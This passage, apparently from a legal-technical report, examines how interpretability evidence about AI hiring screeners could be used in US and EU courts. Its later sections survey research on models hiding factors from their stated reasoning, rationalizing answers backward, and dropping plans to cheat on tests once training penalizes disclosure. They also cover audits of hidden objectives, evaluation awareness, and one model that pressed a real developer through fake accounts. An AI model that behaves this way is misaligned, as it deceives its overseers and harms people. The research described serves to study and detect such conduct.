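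Internal interventions would meet the most resistance. Opposing counsel could ask for the method's error rate, and the expert would have no good answer. Opposing counsel could also cite Mahale's finding that defensible analyses of the same model usually led to different statements about its circuit. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great, and there is a large gap between observing that subtracting a direction changed 30 decisions and concluding that the model relied on race.

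The expert's best chance of getting the evidence admitted is probably to make the narrower claim and test it on the model in dispute, by comparing the edit with name changes and with equally large edits along unrelated directions. If the results hold up, a federal judge could reasonably admit them. Admission is less likely in states such as New York and Pennsylvania, whose courts still apply the older test of general acceptance.

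Experts for the defense must meet the same standard. If a vendor's expert erases a race direction and reports that the decisions stayed the same, the claimant can ask for proof that the erasure worked, because the removal methods that Canby and colleagues tested left most of their target in place.

### From admission to weight

Admission only means that the jury may consider the evidence. The opposing side can still cross-examine the expert and call one of its own, which *Daubert* describes as the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

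In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), older workers who had lost their jobs in a layoff offered statistics comparing several age groups. The trial judge excluded the statistics, partly because the expert hadn't corrected for making several comparisons, as the Bonferroni method would. The appeals court sent the question back, reasoning that a missing correction may sometimes reduce a finding's weight without making it inadmissible. Since the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, judges have had more reason to ask first whether such a flaw makes the method unreliable.

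How much weight a result deserves depends on how much more often it would occur if the model relied on the factor than if it did not. Bayes' rule puts this as

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{reliance})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no reliance})}$$

The imagined analysts caught 80% of the screeners that relied on race and wrongly accused 10% of the rest, so their accusation multiplies the odds that a screener relied on race by 0.80/0.10, or 8. If one screener in ten relies on race, the accusation raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. A claimant with no other evidence would fall just short of "more likely than not". If outcome statistics had already brought the odds to even, the same accusation would raise the probability to 89%, provided that the two kinds of evidence err independently. A judge could properly admit the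 analysis in both cases, but only the second claimant would win.

Title VII gives no right to a jury on a disparate impact claim, so the same judge may both screen the expert's testimony and decide the case. Judges tend to apply Rule 702 less strictly when there is no jury to protect from unreliable testimony.

### From a tendency to one decision

Courts in drug and chemical injury cases separate two questions that an expert on a hiring model would also face. General causation is whether the substance can cause that kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's injury.

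When *Daubert* went back to the federal appeals court that covers California, the court excluded the plaintiffs' experts in 1995. Because the plaintiffs had only statistics to connect the drug to the two children's birth defects, the court said they had to show that it more than doubled the risk. An applicant whose name raised the chance of rejection only from 64% to 70% would fail that test.

In *Karlo*, the appeals court also upheld the exclusion of a psychologist who would have testified about unconscious bias, because his research concerned the general population and he hadn't studied the company's managers. Published results on race directions in Gemma or Mistral would be open to the same objection in a case about a different vendor's model. Those results can support the method, but someone still has to apply it to the screener in dispute.

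General evidence is often enough for a claimant, for example one seeking a court order against a practice. For one person's rejection, a rerun of the application with a different name can show that the change restores the interview. An internal intervention can add to this by showing that editing the model's estimate of race also restores it. This matters most when the employer argues that the changed name altered something other than that estimate.

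### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, but an AI system's output can reach a court without one. A party might submit it with a written certification, or through an employee who, in Furman's words, "pressed the button". Nobody can cross-examine the software, and its flaws may be hard to see. At a 2024 meeting, Judge Richard Sullivan worried that there might be no witness who could explain how a machine had learned, which would put its output beyond "the traditional Daubert analysis", according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*.

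The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules responded by drafting Rule 707. AI output offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if it would be expert testimony coming from a person. In an early draft of the accompanying note, the committee expected judges to consider, among other things, whether the training data were representative enough (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2024).

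Rule 707 would rarely affect the evidence discussed here, because an expert who testifies about a screener's activations is already subject to Rule 702, even if AI tools did much of the analysis. Rule 707 also wouldn't normally cover the screener's scores, because a claimant offers them to show what the employer did, not to prove that the scores are accurate. The rule could matter if a party submitted an automated audit report, or a natural-language autoencoder's description of an applicant's activations, without an expert to testify about it.

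The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules cover such evidence. Many others thought the published term "machine-generated" was too broad.

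On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and kept it for more study. Its parent committee received the matter in June for information only. A revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated and requires advance notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

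The committee had planned a conference on AI evidence for its next meeting, in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes and that a policy lawyer from OpenAI told the judges she didn't expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Coverage of the meeting focused on her warning. Rule 707 is still a draft. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) already put the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away, and by early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

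At the end of 2025, the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a nonbinding guide for judges that includes a chapter on AI for the first time. The chapter covers machine learning, the ways data can bias a system, and the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given output. It encourages judges to ask what a system was built to do and how well its makers tested it for the use at hand. These are also good questions for an interpretability expert, since a race direction found in invented credit decisions, for example, needs separate testing on résumés. The manual also contains the guide to regression that warns judges about omitted variables.

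### The precedent of DNA software

Courts have already accepted evidence from software that few people in the courtroom could follow. Probabilistic genotyping programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix interpret DNA samples that mix several people's DNA. They simulate many ways the mixture could have arisen and report a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect did not contribute})}$$

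In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a murder case, a Pennsylvania appeals court approved the use of TrueAllele. Its developer put the strength of the match at 189 billion, while two other experts using simpler methods on the same sample put it at 13,000 and 23 million.

The leading federal decision is *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), about DNA on a gun. The program STRmix calculated that the DNA mixture was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors and reversed. Laboratories had tested STRmix on mixtures from known people, and more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it. In one study of people known not to have contributed to a mixture, STRmix excluded them about 99% of the time. The court left the remaining criticisms for the defense to raise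 at trial.

Those criticisms were serious. In 2016 President Obama's council of science advisers found such programs reliable for three-person mixtures only if the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA, and Gissantaner's supposed share was 7%. In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, said there was too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliably DNA mixtures are interpreted. The programs can also give conflicting results. In a New York murder case, *People v. Hillary* (2016), STRmix linked the defendant to the sample and TrueAllele did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local crime laboratory hadn't validated the program for its own use.

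The precedent is encouraging for interpretability in one way, because no court demanded that jurors be able to follow the computation. Testing against known answers persuaded the judges in *Gissantaner*. A laboratory can mix blood from three volunteers and know who contributed, but researchers have only begun to build hiring models whose reliance on race they know. The history suggests that courts may admit a method before independent scientists have settled how well it works, and that each admission makes the next one easier. Anyone who thinks courts admitted DNA methods too quickly should want the error-rate study of interpretability methods done before the first big case.

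### Explanations and the burden of proof in the EU

Courts in most EU countries have no equivalent of Rule 702. The judge often appoints the expert and is free to decide how much weight to give the evidence. EU law does more than American law to obtain an explanation from whoever used the system, and it more readily requires an employer to justify an unexplained result.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications as high-risk. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer, not the vendor, owes this explanation. The article doesn't require a causal test, so an employer might try to satisfy it with a general description that never mentions a forbidden factor.

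Annex IV lists what the vendor must document, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimizes for, and tests for potentially discriminatory effects. This documentation could be valuable evidence, but the vendor prepares it for regulators, not for rejected applicants. National equality bodies can seek access to it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have let courts order its disclosure to people suing for damages.

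Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for hiring systems, including Annex IV, from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in the postponed chapter. Employers can therefore argue that applicants must also wait until December 2027 to rely on Article 86.

Data protection law already offers something similar for fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is essentially a counterfactual input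 test of one decision.

Opacity can also shift the burden of proof. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements that nobody outside management could explain, and women earned less on average. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a fairly large group of workers, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer in Germany applied twice for the same job and was rejected both times without an interview. She had no right to know whom the company hired, but a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as part of her evidence.

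Under these rules, a claimant who shows a clear disparity may never need to examine the model's internals if the employer offers no explanation. The employer might need to, because rebutting a presumption of direct discrimination requires it to prove that the protected characteristic played no part. A probe that fails to find race, or an edit that doesn't change the model's output, would be weak support for that.

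### No reported case yet

No court appears to have decided a reported discrimination case based on a model's activations or on what happened when an expert changed them. The closest cases in the United States are the DNA cases, but those disputes were about source code and validation studies.

In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a German copyright case, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine songs because short prompts made the chatbot reproduce them. The court needed no expert to locate the lyrics in the weights. Lawyers in a discrimination case have the same incentive to use outputs when they can, since a judge can quickly understand two résumés and the model's two answers. Courts are more likely to first give internal evidence serious consideration in a dispute that input tests can't settle, such as one about dialect.

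## When the model's stated reasons leave out the real one

In the last *McDonnell Douglas* step, a claimant tries to show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. If that reason comes from a language model's chain of thought, "pretext" could mean omission, rationalization or concealment. Omission means that a factor affected the decision but is missing from the stated reasons. Rationalization means that the stated reasons did not lead to the decision, and that the model generated them to fit it. Concealment means that the model left the factor out because of what disclosing it would lead to, such as a penalty or a correction. Rationalization and concealment both take more evidence to prove than omission does. Neither implies the other, since a model could hide one factor while giving other reasons that are true.

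### A toy screener that gives reasons

Suppose the toy screener gives a written reason for every rejection, and an applicant from group B with *q* = 7 receives "qualifications too low". Switching *g* turns the rejection into an interview, so the group signal affected the decision and the written reason omitted it. A tester can show this without access to the screener's internals.

The stated reason is true but incomplete. Raising *q* to 9 would also have earned this applicant an interview, so the qualification and the group signal were both but-for causes. If the stated reason had been the application's arrival time, which the screener never receives, it would have been a rationalization. A tester can check for rationalization by changing the stated factor in the application and seeing whether the decision changes.

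Concealment is harder to prove. The table describes three programs that could write the reason for this applicant.

| Writer | Information it receives | Reason if it expects a review | Reason if it expects no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *q* and the decision | qualifications | qualifications |
| Second | *q*, *u* and the decision | qualifications | qualifications |
| Third | *q*, *u*, the decision and an estimate of whether anyone will review the text | qualifications | group B |

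All three writers produce the same text whenever somebody checks. The first has no information about the group. The second has the information, but its training examples only gave qualifications as a reason. Only the third leaves out the group because it predicts a review. An analyst could prove this by changing that writer's estimate from "review" to "no review" and finding that the reason changes to "group B" while the score stays at 5.

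For a language model, the analyst would have to show that the model represents the factor while it writes, that it represents something about the consequences of disclosing the factor, and that changing the second representation makes the model mention it. The analyst could show the first with a probe, but would need an intervention to show the last.

### Planted hints

To study omission, researchers usually ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. They look for cases where the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the model's stated reasoning. This is a counterfactual input test with a hint in place of race. Researchers don't have to settle what the hint stands for, which avoids much of the trouble with using names to signal race.

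In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) established the method of adding a clue that points to an answer and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or told the model which answer the user favored. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the answer the clue pointed to, only one mentioned the clue.

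The researchers also ran a test that resembles a discrimination case. Each story gave weak evidence about two people, for example a Black man and a white man who might have been buying drugs, and a second version swapped the evidence between them. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. Often the tested model chose the same person both times and cited whatever evidence that version gave about him.

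Developers train later models to reason at much greater length. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of these models with six kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the omissions.

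Some of these changes would have happened without the hint, because the models sample their answers, and a model can't omit a factor that had no effect. Chen and colleagues correct for this. Let *p* be how often the answer changes to the hinted option, *r* how often it changes to some other option, and *n* the number of options. If random changes spread evenly, the share of changes to the hinted option that are really due to the hint is

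$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{r}{(n-2)\,p}$$

Suppose there are four options, *p* is 30% and *r* is 6%. The model then changes to each of the two remaining options 3% of the time by chance. It would change to the hinted option by chance 3% of the time too, which leaves 27 of the 30 percentage points attributable to the hint, so α is 27/30, or 0.9. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of all changes to the hinted option, the corrected figure is 25%/0.9, or about 28%.

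The problem persists in newer experiments. The planted expert in Eftekharizadeh's 2026 test and the applicant's religion in the loan experiment both changed answers but were rarely among the stated reasons.

How often a model leaves a factor out of its stated reasons depends heavily on how much reasoning it needs to use that factor. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) made hints harder to use, so that a model had to work through several steps to get an answer from them, and those steps generally appeared in its written reasoning. This is reassuring about complicated schemes, which a model may be unable to carry out without writing them down, but much less so about race, which a model can pick up from a name without writing anything.

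### Reasons that do no work

To show rationalization, a tester has to find out whether the model's stated reasons affected its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or left it out, and compared the final answers. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

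If a model gives the same answer without its written reasoning, it may still be relying on the same considerations, provided it can take account of them internally. The result shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was false. A more direct test is to change the factor the model cites. If the loan model cites a debt ratio when it rejects an applicant, a tester can lower the ratio and see whether the model then approves the loan.

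Internal evidence can go further by showing whether the answer came before the stated reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round down, a calculation it couldn't do reliably. The user added that they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is wrong but gives exactly 4. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had worked backward, dividing the user's answer by 5 to get the 0.8 it presented as a calculated cosine.

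This is the clearest demonstration of rationalization from inside a model, but it is only one example, and the tracing relied on an approximate copy of the network built from more readable parts. Changing the answer the user suggests could provide more evidence. If the user had suggested 3, a model working backward should report a cosine of about 0.6.

An analyst could look for the same pattern in a loan decision by checking whether the model's activations encode a verdict before it writes the first word of its reasoning. If copying in activations for the opposite verdict changed how the model described the same debt ratio, the description must have depended on the verdict.

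### When training penalizes disclosure

A model can also learn to omit its plans from its stated reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They were training a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem, and it often stated this plan in its reasoning. When they added a penalty for reasoning that revealed cheating, the model largely stopped stating the plan, but much of the cheating continued.

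Google later did something similar by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts taken without a mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

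Other developers have had trouble keeping the chain of thought separate from grading. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot", a practice the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report.

Google's model omitted its shortcuts more often when training penalized disclosing them. The training record can therefore show that pressure against disclosure caused the omissions, which a hint experiment cannot establish. It can't show whether the model was concealing the shortcuts, because the penalty favors any change that removes the penalized sentences. The resulting model could be like the toy screener's third writer, which leaves things out when it expects a review, or like the second, which has stopped producing that kind of sentence. Only an internal test could show that the model represents a reviewer and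 omits the shortcut for that reason.

If a developer penalizes a model for mentioning an applicant's race in its reasoning, the model might mention race less often but make the same decisions. A court may care more about that penalty than about anything the model represents, because people chose to impose it.

### When a model's self-report counts as evidence

Because a model's stated reasons can be incomplete, invented or shaped by a penalty, its statement "I did not consider race" may be weak evidence that it ignored race. Drawing on the philosophy of testimony, Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a statement is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the system making it (the reference condition) and depends on the state it reports (the causation condition). A weather report, for example, is evidence about the weather because the weather is one of the reasons the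 speaker made it.

The causation condition has a natural experimental form:

$$P(\text{report} \mid \text{do}(\text{state present})) \neq P(\text{report} \mid \text{do}(\text{state absent}))$$

Here "do" means setting the state instead of just observing it. Suppose the toy screener prints "group membership played no part" on every letter. The sentence is equally likely whether *u* is working or set to 0, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds of reliance. It may be true for group A's applicants with *q* = 9, but it still isn't evidence.

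Šekrst applied the two conditions to statements about consciousness, using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published their training data and intermediate versions. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text the models were initially trained on, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant. Without the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, the tuned models largely reverted to describing themselves as they had before. This formatting affected the answers more than any rewording of the question did. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

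The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems, and consciousness is an unusually hard subject to check. A hiring decision is easier to check because a tester can find out by other means whether the name mattered. The method still applies well to hiring. If a developer trained a model on examples of assistants denying prejudice, that training explains why the model denies it, whether or not names affect its decisions.

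A model's report can be reliable without being causally connected to the state it describes. Models can describe or predict their own decisions fairly well, but the CHIVE study found no sign that this accuracy comes from special access to their own workings. A report learned from training data might be useful for the behavior those data covered. But Karvonen and Marks found that realistic prompts can bring out racial bias, and if an employer's new prompt did so, there would be no reason to expect the report to change.

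In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) directly tested whether a model's reports about its internal states causally depend on those states. He added a direction representing a concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, it almost never claimed to notice one.

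So some reports by a large model do depend on its internal state, but a "yes" is stronger evidence than a "no". The model hardly ever said "yes" without an injection, so a "yes" would be strong evidence of one. It said "no" in about 80% of the trials with an injection and nearly all of those without, so a "no" multiplies the odds of an injection by about 0.8. If the same figures held for reliance on race, a denial would lower a 50% chance that the model relied on race only to 44%. Nobody has measured these figures for race, and training a model not to admit bias could make its denials even weaker evidence.

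### Auditing a model with a planted objective

The evidence for concealment is clearest when researchers have trained a model to conceal something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned about the flaws from invented documents and exploited even some that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this objective.

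Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data. The result is often cited as a success for interpretability, and sparse autoencoders did help, but the successful teams could also search the training documents. A court-appointed expert who received a hiring model's weights without its training data would be in a weaker position than those teams.

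One method in the study was to have the model write the user's next message. Writing as the user, the model revealed information that it withheld as the assistant. The information was therefore present in the model, and its disclosure depended on whose turn the model was writing. The researchers knew why the assistant withheld the information because they had trained it to do so.

Sheshadri and colleagues turned this kind of exercise into the *AuditBench* benchmark, replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. The best tool used only text. Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped only when the researchers had trained the models in certain ways. In the table, the milder training against confession used example answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger training also penalized confessions. The last column averages five internal tools.

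| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | milder | from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | milder | almost none |
| Documents describing it | stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Internal tools were sometimes very useful. On one of the models whose hidden behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, although two text-based tools reached 15. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles.

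One tool, which pushed activations along a direction for honesty, lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The edited models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. So if an analyst changed a hiring model's activations until it wrote "I rejected her because she is Black", the admission alone would prove very little. It would count as evidence only if it appeared for applicants whose decision changes with the name and not for the others. In the toy screener, it should appear for the 30 members of group B with *q* = 7 but not for the 30 with *q* = 5, unless the admission is about the score rather than the decision.

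### Why planted behaviors may be easier to read

Most of these results come from models fine-tuned for the experiment, which means they were given a short round of extra training on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training and found that the differences revealed its subject, even on unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such traces could make their models easier to audit than a model whose behavior arose more diffusely.

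Models trained on documents may be easier still, because those documents describe the models' own behavior. An analyst can then look for a recognizable idea, such as "this model favors Russia's interests". A hiring model that picked up a 3-point preference from millions of ordinary texts need not contain any statement of that preference. It might estimate race, and that estimate might slightly affect its decision, without the model representing the connection between the two. Its stated reasons would leave out race, but it would have no representation of its own bias to conceal.

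The researchers trained their models to resist questioning, and a natural bias may not have that protection. But input tests already find many unprotected biases, so the cases where internal evidence is most needed may also be least like the benchmarks.

### Did the model suspect a test?

Some questions about a model's reasons can't be answered by changing a single detail, such as the name on a résumé. Developers place new models in invented scenarios to test whether they will deceive people or sabotage work. If a model behaves well, developers need to know whether it would have done the same in a real situation. They can make the scenario more realistic, but they can't be sure that the model treats it as real, and the edit may change the incentive to misbehave as well as how likely the model is to treat it as a test.

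In an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either cause would produce the same good behavior in the test.

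Developers have begun to use internal evidence on this question in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. An early example is the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations that an automated auditor ran. It could have recognized that possibility in other conversations without mentioning it, so Anthropic's researchers looked for representations related to fake or suspicious situations and found that some had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these representations and repeated the tests, misbehavior increased in some cases, though generally not beyond the level of earlier models.

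That increase is evidence that something like suspicion was improving the model's test results. But as with edits to race directions, the edit may have been incomplete or disturbed something else. A direction that separates realistic from artificial scenarios could also track a style of writing.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a model whose response to being tested was known, because they had trained it in. The model wrote code with type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program uses, more often when it believed it was being evaluated. A cue in the prompt told it that it was in a test. When they added a direction taken from the model before this training, it wrote code as if it were in real use, even with the cue present. So suppressing a suspicion can work, but this suspicion was planted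 and had an obvious cue. The success rate for natural suspicions is unknown.

By 2026, safety documents regularly covered evaluation awareness. The assessment of biological and chemical risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases one of its arguments against hidden misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies that nobody has detected) on the company's alignment assessment. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If so, the assessment is weaker than it appears.

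### METR's review of Anthropic's case

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning how well it could detect a real problem. METR saw a risk that the model's awareness of being evaluated had weakened the results.

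In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

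Their agreement with the conclusion therefore gives little reason to trust the evidence for it. A model that can't do catastrophic harm is safe in that respect whatever it conceals, but this argument stops working as models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it's hard to tell whether models do well on alignment benchmarks because they are safer or because training taught them to game the benchmarks.

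The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says the review's conclusions didn't change during the process. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
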